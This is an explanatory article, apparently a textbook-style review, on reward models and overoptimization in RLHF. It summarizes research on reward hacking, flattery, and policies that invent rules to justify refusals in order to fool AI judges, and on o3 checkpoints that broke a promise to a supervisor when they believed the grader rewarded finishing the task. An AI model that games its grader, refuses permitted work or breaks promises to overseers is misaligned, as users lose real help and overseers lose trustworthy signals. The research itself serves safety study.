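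*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a checker is reliable only to the extent that its rule is correct and complete. The choice of rule matters even when the right answer is clear. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rules for scoring answers to questions, with three training runs for each. Rewarding only exact matches with the expected answer worked worst every time, even when success was measured by exact matches. A rule that gave partial credit for overlapping words did better.

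### What laboratories used in 2025 and 2026

Most of the technical reports from this period describe GRPO or something close to it. Nemotron 3 Nano used it with 16 answers per prompt. NVIDIA's larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also used it, in a version where the policy keeps writing answers during training. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model for coding and other long tasks, subtracts the group's mean from each reward but leaves out the division. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of its V4 model with GRPO, then merged them by training a single model to match their output probabilities.

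Automatic checkers are just as widespread. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards, or on rewards from a written list of criteria, as a standard stage. GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 coding environments with tests that run automatically. NVIDIA used verifiable rewards for Nemotron 3 Ultra in a single stage that covered mathematics and code as well as chat and safety, where correct answers are less obvious.

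Developers give two reasons for avoiding reward models where they can. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained its coding model only on prompts with a clear test of correctness. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this meant it didn't need a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the useful signal. DeepSeek was more worried about reward hacking. Its 2025 report on the R1 model, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), says that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. DeepSeek therefore trained R1-Zero, the first version, using rules that checked accuracy and format.

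Some developers have returned to critics for long tasks. An agent repairing software may take hundreds of steps before any test runs, and GRPO spreads one final reward evenly over all of them. KAT-Coder-V2.5 uses PPO partly to penalize a single bad step, such as a faulty tool call, without penalizing the whole attempt. T1 also uses PPO, with a critic as large as the policy.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO and found that neither was always better. PPO generally led when each update used few attempts, and GRPO often caught up or overtook it when there were many. GRPO needed more attempts per update to catch up on longer tasks. Learning more from each attempt also matters more when attempts take a lot of resources, and in the paper's command-line experiments, producing them took about 80% of GRPO's computing time. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) likewise found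 that methods with a value network needed fewer samples. An animal's situation favours a critic most strongly, because its tasks are long, its attempts take a lot of time and effort, and it can make only one at a time.

These reports come mainly from developers who release their models' weights. The companies behind the strongest closed models publish much less about their training, so GRPO's lead in the published reports may not hold for the whole industry.

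### Four differences inside "frozen and external"

Describing the reward model as frozen and external, in contrast to the brain's critic, conflates four questions whose answers vary independently. They are whether the evaluator changes while the policy learns, whether it uses the policy's representations of the world, whether an outside signal keeps correcting it, and whether it issues reward or predicts it.

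| Evaluator | Updated while the policy learns? | Shares the policy's representations? | Corrected by an outside signal? | Issues or predicts reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate reward | Hardly at all | Mostly not, though it may respond to some learned ones | Only by natural selection, over generations | Issues |
| Brain's critic | Yes, throughout life | Largely, since critic and actor both draw on the cortex | Yes, through innate reward, as when bad food causes illness | Predicts |
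| PPO value network | Yes, after every batch | Depends on the design | Only as far as the reward it predicts carries one | Predicts |
| Reward model | No, while frozen | Separate network, often from the same pretrained model | Not during the run; human labels shaped it beforehand | Issues |
| Automatic checker | No | No | Only if developers rewrite it | Issues |

The source of the value network's outside signal matters for the argument from human development. In RLHF, PPO's value network (its critic) keeps learning, but the reward that corrects it comes from a frozen reward model, so its learning adds no new information about what people want. If the reward model overrates long answers, a perfect value network will predict high scores for them. When the reward comes from a checker that runs code, it does depend on whether the code works, but only in the cases the tests cover.

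An evaluator can also be frozen without being external. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the judge is a copy of the policy from before training, so the two start with the same representations. The judge compares each answer with the others in its group on one written criterion at a time, and the answer's reward for that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. The method adds criteria during training and gives the newest half of the total weight, so with three criteria the older two get a quarter each. The same answer can therefore earn a different reward later in training, even though the judge's parameters stay fixed.

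DeepSeek has moved furthest from using a frozen, external reward model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, using several votes per answer to make its judgments more reliable. *DeepSeek V4* describes a policy that also serves as the generative reward model on tasks that are hard to check. Reinforcement learning trains both roles together, using written criteria and a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is highly robust.

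In the table's first two columns, this evaluator looks like the brain's critic, because it keeps learning and shares the policy's representations. In the last column, it still looks like innate reward. If the brain's critic predicts too much reward from a lunch, eating the lunch produces a reward that doesn't depend on the critic, and the prediction falls. But the policy learns to write more of whatever answers a reward-issuing judge overrates, and only an outside signal, such as the human annotations, can reveal the mistake.

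## What happens when a policy is trained against a fixed reward model

A frozen reward model gets no new feedback while a policy trains against it, so any mistake in its scores lasts for the whole run. These mistakes matter little at first. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of answers much like those the policy is writing, so most of its scores are about right and training on them improves the answers. As the policy changes, its answers look less like the ones people compared, and the scores become less reliable. Some answers now score too low and others too high, and of these, training makes only the overrated ones more common.

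### How training finds the errors

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers contains an odd phrase that adds nothing, and the reward model scores those answers 3 points too high. All other answers score the same. A few thousand comparisons might not include the phrase. With a KL penalty weight β of 1, the phrase appears in about 0.2% of the best policy's answers, and probably nobody notices. With the same faulty reward model, it appears in about 69% when β is 0.3 and in more than 99% when β is 0.2.

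The reward model gives the thousandth answer with the phrase the same 3 extra points as the first. As PPO's value network learns to predict those points, its error δ shrinks towards zero, but the policy stops changing only once nearly every answer contains the phrase.

In his textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized policy also scores high on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what users want.

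### The gold reward model

Finding when quality starts to fall means measuring it throughout training, which would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against the frozen proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without more human labels, they could compare the proxy score with the "true" score as optimization went on.

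They optimized with reinforcement learning, using PPO mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights, but the distribution of chosen answers still differs from the policy's own, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

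Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the average gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to data, and have nothing to do with the learning rate or the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α makes the score rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. Here is an illustrative case with α = 1 and β = 0.5:

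| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −0.98 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | −4.00 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 55 | out of reach | 0 |

The gold model's score for best-of-n peaks at d = 1, which corresponds to choosing from about 6 answers. Choosing from about 147 raises d to 2, where the chosen answer scores no better on average than one picked at random. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4, where the policy scores no better than before training. The proxy score doesn't reveal this decline, because in the experiments it kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

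The fitted constants differed between the two methods, so the table can't be used to tell which is better. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement, but it reached a slightly higher gold score at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

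### What moves the peak

A larger proxy reward model delays the decline. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed with the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d ≈ 2.7 to d ≈ 4.5 and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score. So the proxies lacked information about how the gold model scored responses, which more training on the same labels couldn't provide.

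Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. When they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although a larger policy might have been expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less. These results are only partly reassuring, because they cover just two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

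Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data can take a policy. In their model, the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the best the policy can do is pick the best relevant one among them, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p at 1 and K large, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 38%. It also raises the useful KL divergence from about 7.6 to 14.5. Beyond that, moving the policy further can't add anything, and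 it risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger ones. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. Their proof also assumes that someone chose the pairs without knowing which answers were good, so it doesn't cover developers who collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

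### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Training against an imperfect score doesn't have to make answers worse. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random noise, and quality and noise vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher scores still tend to be better. Gao and colleagues show that noise like this can't produce a peak in true quality, at least if it is normally distributed and unrelated to quality.

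They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then keeps adding text after it stops helping. The reward model's error is related to quality in this case, because the longest answers are the most overrated and among the worst.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point with the opposite example. If every score is 5 points too high, the ranking is still perfect, so choosing by the scores can't do harm. The paper also describes work showing that the true score can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Gao's curve is therefore common, but an imperfect reward model doesn't always produce it.

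### When a KL penalty helps

The KL penalty is the standard defence against overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. When the policy had moved a given distance from its starting point, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although the penalty raised the proxy score. They add that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

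Stopping early is still useful if large errors lie far from the starting policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether they do depends on how often the starting model produces answers with extreme errors. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the chance of an error falls at least exponentially as errors get larger, so reaching huge errors requires a large KL divergence from the starting policy. If the errors are also unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality keeps growing as developers relax the KL penalty.

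When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, extreme errors are rare but still common enough for a policy to exploit despite a KL penalty. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers is worthless but scores 10,000 points too high. A policy that gives such an answer once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006, so with a penalty weight of 0.1 it loses about 0.0006 points. Its score rises, but its answers are no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

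Heavy tails don't seem to explain the failures seen so far. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that would score as high as possible. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible string, and future rewards may behave differently. For example, financial returns, which a trading system might use as its reward, are known to be heavy-tailed.

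Gao and colleagues found a lot of overoptimization, which should not occur if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably related to quality, as in the example of long answers. In that case, a KL penalty may fail even when the tails are light.

The penalty can also hold back real improvement. In one experiment from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a checker accepted some wrong answers as well as right ones, and training had begun to favour the right ones. A stronger KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, and accuracy dropped from 98% to 82%. The penalty helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

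A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was only about 0.007. Many training programs average this figure over tokens, so the change across a whole answer may have been larger, but a developer watching for a large number would have seen nothing unusual. On a larger test at the end of training, the model got wrong 141 questions it had originally got right and improved on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

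Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the penalty slows training, and that GLM-4.5 and Olmo were recently reported to be trained without it on rule-based rewards. They warn that omitting it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge. They propose penalizing the size of the policy's gradient instead. This steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy changes the reward a lot, on the theory that such peaks are often errors. In an experiment with school mathematics problems and an AI judge, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to fool the judge, and the new penalty prevented this. The new penalty also outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments. It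 may not help where a reward model is wrong about a broad class of answers, because the reward there could be high without forming a narrow peak.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not correct the reward model's errors. Some people attribute RLHF's safety so far to this kind of mild optimization. If they are right, that safety depends on developers continuing to limit how strongly they optimize.

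### The same curve in newer systems

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the ones in the dataset. Correcting for length did not prevent quality from declining. DPO's fixed comparisons have the same limitation as a frozen reward model, since they contain no judgments of what the policy later learns to write.

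Written criteria can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. During training, a small AI judge checked each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded answers to separate test questions. In the medical run with the largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

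Yang and colleagues then randomly left out some of the criteria at each step. With about half of them missing, the largest model's average score late in training was 2 points higher on the medical test and 7 points higher on the science test. Its best score barely changed, and its science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Leaving out criteria made it harder for the policy to rely on one trick but gave the judge no new information about which answers were good.

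### Broken text and competent exploitation

Degenerate outputs are far easier for people to spot than other high-scoring bad answers, because a developer who reads a few can see that something has gone wrong. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Late in Yang and colleagues' training without dropout, answers consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the maximum length.

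In competent exploitation, the policy earns reward by writing fluent text with features that the evaluator mistakes for quality. The legal model's jargon is a mild case. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it told them this was powerful. Training on preference data can produce such flattery if people reward supportive answers more than accurate ones. Gao's experiments couldn't have detected this kind of failure, because the gold labels served as the truth in them.

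Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with newer models and found a policy that fooled even the gold judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge and labelled data for training smaller judges. Some of these scored responses immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. After training, both types agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test set.

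The policies trained against the immediate judges followed the familiar pattern, in which training rewards rose and then gold scores fell. Those trained against the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that these policies had learned to refuse requests. The policy would claim that the request broke the rules, invent a rule to fit it, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The gold judge gave these refusals high marks, even though its instructions included a rule meant to stop answers written to win high scores.

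The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. When GPT-4.1 compared answers on the creative writing section of a public benchmark, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty because adding one hadn't improved their results.

This is roughly the case that Gao and colleagues said their formulas might not cover. The gold score never started to fall, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that training had succeeded. The case also shows that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how reliable it will be once a policy is trained against it. Wang and colleagues describe a broader change of this kind, in which larger models under heavier training go beyond isolated tricks.

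### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A policy can learn a trick that earns reward without having any concept of a grader. It could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which would be useful in almost any training task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking and define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They describe the test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog that accompanies a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

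Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore created a case where the two goals conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which implied that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that implied the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents implied graders prefer, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the user's. They didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test and change its behaviour.

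The researchers first tried the method on three models trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases, though the model trained to please users still favoured the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented EU law. Their choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

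The clearest result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then couldn't finish the work without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference, so the late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. Before reading any documents, it already broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case. The documents therefore didn't teach it to lie, but learning that the grader valued honesty made it stop. A similar gap appeared in a task about falsifying reports.

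The increase was smaller on two of the four main coding tests, and for some pairings it was uncertain or slightly negative. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the overall rise. They also tested versions of two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

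This evidence concerns training against graders in general. The o3 run wasn't a test of a frozen reward model, and the study had no comparison run in which the grader kept learning, so it can't show that freezing caused the trend. It does suggest that better scores can't fix everything. Correcting the score of an odd phrase removes the reason to write it, but a policy that has learned to reason about what its grader will reward could keep doing so after the correction.

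## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Developers commonly freeze the reward model during RLHF, but they can also keep training it. One of the early systems that learned from human comparisons trained its reward model throughout the run, and Anthropic later refreshed its reward models with new human data about once a week.

### From continuous updates to weekly ones

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. While the policy learned from the reward model's scores, people compared clips of its recent behavior, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. People made the most comparisons early on and fewer as training continued. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward model from the start and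 left some labels for situations it reached only later.

To find out what the later labels contributed, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the beginning. They used the same number of labels, generated from the true score instead of by people, and the results were poor. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, presumably because an untrained policy produces few examples of good play. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training.

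In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied a slower version of this to language models at Anthropic. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data, since earlier models had rarely written answers good enough to score that high. In each round, they trained the best policy they could and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those. They called this "online" training, but noted that their use of the word was unusual because each round trained new models instead of updating the old ones. Each reward model still stayed frozen while a policy trained against it.

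Bai and colleagues tested whether the new data helped because it was new or because there was more of it. They trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set contained only comparisons of answers from early models. The other was an even mixture of three kinds of comparisons: those of early-model answers, those of answers that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and those of answers from policies trained in later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the source of the comparisons mattered.

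Judging answers also became harder as the policies improved. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between answers from early models, but on only 67% of comparisons between answers from later policies.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also from 2022, ran two rounds of a similar cycle in a virtual world where people asked agents to build towers. It did not settle how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

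The main reason to freeze a reward model is cost. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated rounds of human labelling effective but expensive and slow. For the Atari experiments, 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage, but a page of legal advice takes much longer to judge than a two-second clip of Pong. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, note that researchers widely report much better results from repeated rounds, but that most open-source projects can't afford fresh human labels. Their own recipe instead labelled each round's new answers with a fixed preference model trained on public datasets.

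Researchers still use frozen evaluators where they seem good enough. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a policy to propose ideas for improving machine-learning systems. The reward came entirely from a frozen model that predicted whether each idea would work, and no experiments checked those predictions during training. The predictions were still useful for training the policy, most clearly on a graph-generation task.

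### What a fresh label repairs

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which train will get them to Leeds before nine. The starting model names the right train 30% of the time and usually answers "I don't know". Once in 1,000 times it names a train that doesn't exist, with a convincing platform number. Once in 100,000 times it names the right train but falsely adds that the ticket is refundable. The reward model scores the right answer 2 and "I don't know" 0, but it scores both rare answers 3 because the comparisons it was trained on included nothing like them.

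The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), as before. With β at 0.1, its answers change like this:

| Answer | Starting model | Best policy at first | After people correct the invented train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right train | 30% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Invented train | 0.1% | 97.7% | almost 0 |
| Right train, false refund promise | 0.001% | 1.0% | 42% |
| "I don't know" | 69.9% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

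The policy now invents trains nearly every time, so the mistake will appear in any sample of its answers. People compare the invented train with the right one, and 95% choose the right one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this puts the invented train's score 3 points below the right one's, so it drops from 3 to −1. The policy stops inventing trains, but the false refund promise goes from 1% of its answers to 42%. That mistake was too rare to notice before, and it needs its own label. In a real reward model, one label also changes the scores of similar answers, which can make the next correction easier or introduce a new mistake.

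The correction worked because people labelled the policy's new behaviour correctly. Retraining the reward model on the old comparisons would not have corrected its error about the invented train, because none of those comparisons included one. If the reward model had labelled the pair itself, it would have preferred the invented train, 3 to 2, and the update would have widened the gap. If the platform number had led people to believe the train was real, their labels would have reinforced the mistake. Updating a reward model repairs errors caused by distribution shift only if someone or something supplies a correct label for the new behaviour.

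Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeatedly retraining the reward model with labels that were always right. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it.

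In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point had negative gold scores, but by the fourth round, scores stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones. This makes sense in the train example, since a reward model no longer trained on the label for invented trains could start overrating them again.

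The table assumes that the policy reaches the best solution for each new reward model, but a real policy has to get there from where the last round left it. When Wolf and colleagues restarted each round from the original model, results improved every time. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it didn't recover after overoptimizing in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety. When a policy has almost stopped writing good answers, a corrected reward model has few to reward. A person with a bad habit can't return to a saved copy, as developers can with a model, and has to change the habit through further learning.

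What an evaluator learns from correct labels may also fail to carry over to new places. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied self-driving policies that trained on choices made by a learned evaluator. Before this training, the evaluator's choices were slightly better than the policy's in the cities the evaluator had learned from, but worse in Boston, which was new to it. Refreshing the evaluator during training didn't fix this. In the control runs, the refreshed evaluators' rankings agreed with the true driving score in Boston less than the original evaluator's had.

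### Labels from an automatic checker

If people are too slow to label during a run, an automatic checker can do it for tasks with definite answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines a checker with a reward model for mathematics problems. The checker, Math-Verify, compares the final result with a reference answer. On a test set, 96% of the answers it accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right ones, because it often couldn't find or read a result in an unexpected format. A reward model handles unusual formats better but is easier to exploit. *Cooper* therefore uses the reward model to score the policy's answers, and the checker to choose examples for updating the reward model.

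Hong and colleagues first trained the reward model, which is given the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer. Its training data came from 11 language models' answers to problems from seven datasets. They had Math-Verify and an AI judge label each answer as right or wrong, and kept the 58,700 on which the two agreed.

Each step of the main run then updates both models without any human labeling. The policy writes 16 answers to a problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. From the same 16 answers, the algorithm randomly picks one that the checker accepts. An assistant model rewrites it so that the reasoning leads to a wrong result, trying again until the checker rejects the rewritten version. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewritten version, using the same Bradley-Terry penalty as in ordinary RLHF.

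Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with training against the same reward model kept frozen, and with using the checker alone as the reward. The main policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and one of the tests was MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. With the frozen reward model, accuracy on MATH500 reached about 58% and then fell below 52% around step 120. At about the same time, the training reward jumped to nearly 1, its maximum, so the policy had found a way to get almost any answer accepted. With Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

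The frozen run may have become much worse later on. The paper's results table gives it 29.7% on MATH500, a much larger fall than the text describes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The table also contains an error, because it lists the frozen run's average over five tests as 38.9%, but the five scores average 29.2%. By either average, the frozen run ended well below the starting model's 54.9%. A one-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

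Cooper's gain over training with the checker alone was much smaller. The checker alone reached 57.55% on MATH500, and Cooper scored about half a point higher, both there and on average over the five tests. The experiment is good evidence that a stream of reliable labels can stop a policy from exploiting a reward model, but weak evidence that a developer with a checker also needs the reward model.

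The reason the updates worked is less clear. In the train example, people labelled the answer that the reward model had overrated. Cooper's wrong examples are rewritten versions of right answers, so its reward model isn't trained directly to mark down the policy's latest way of earning undeserved reward. The two answers in a pair should be similar except where the rewriting changed the reasoning and the result, which may help the reward model score answers by whether the result is right. Hong and colleagues didn't report a run with a reward model that was trained on such pairs beforehand and then frozen, so the kind of example may have mattered as much as updating the reward model during the run.

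As in Liu and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, accuracy on a fixed test set did not reveal the problem. The updated reward model stayed within about half a percentage point of 89.7% throughout, and the frozen version had started at 89.4%.

Cooper probably prevents exploitation better than it reverses it. If the checker accepts none of the 16 answers to a problem, the reward model learns nothing from that problem. A policy that was already exploiting the reward model would write few correct answers, so the reward model would get few corrections.

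Hong and colleagues think the approach could extend to any field where a checker can verify some of the answers, but they tested it only on mathematics, with 10,000 training problems and two small models. The first limitation they list is its dependence on checkers. Programming tasks with good tests are fairly similar to mathematics. But a request for advice about a divorce has no reference answer, and choosing a reply to count as the correct example would require the kind of judgment the reward model is meant to provide.

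For tasks like this, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a model to write feedback on a policy's drafts. An AI judge provides the reward for that training. In one version the judge rates only the feedback, in another it rates only whether the revised draft is better, and in a third it rates both. The feedback model keeps learning, but the judge it learns from can also make mistakes.

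### Reading the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, R2M, that updates the reward model throughout training without new outside labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes text. An ordinary reward model receives only the finished answer. Huang and colleagues found that the hidden states in the policy's deeper layers contain information about the quality of an answer. Two answers with the same human preference label had more similar hidden states, on average, than two with different labels.

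R2M adds a small attention module that extracts relevant information from the hidden states of the policy's last layer and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The reward model relies mostly on its own representation at first and gives the hidden states more weight as training continues. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as better, and trains the reward model on these pairs. The loss also includes a term that pushes scores apart when the answers in a group score nearly the same. Each update takes little compute because it changes only the attention module and the final scoring layer, while the large language model inside the reward model stays frozen.

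Retraining the reward model improved the policies. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO won 39.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark of chatbot answers, up from 32.6% with the frozen reward model. On summaries of forum posts, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.2% to 81.0%.

The reward model improved too. On held-out comparisons from a public dataset, the original model picked the preferred answer 72.3% of the time. Adding the untrained attention module lowered this to about 69%, but after the run it was 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the policy did worse than with the ordinary frozen reward model. When they updated only the scoring layer, without hidden states, they got a smaller gain. The hidden states therefore contributed something that repeated training on the reward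 model's own scores did not.

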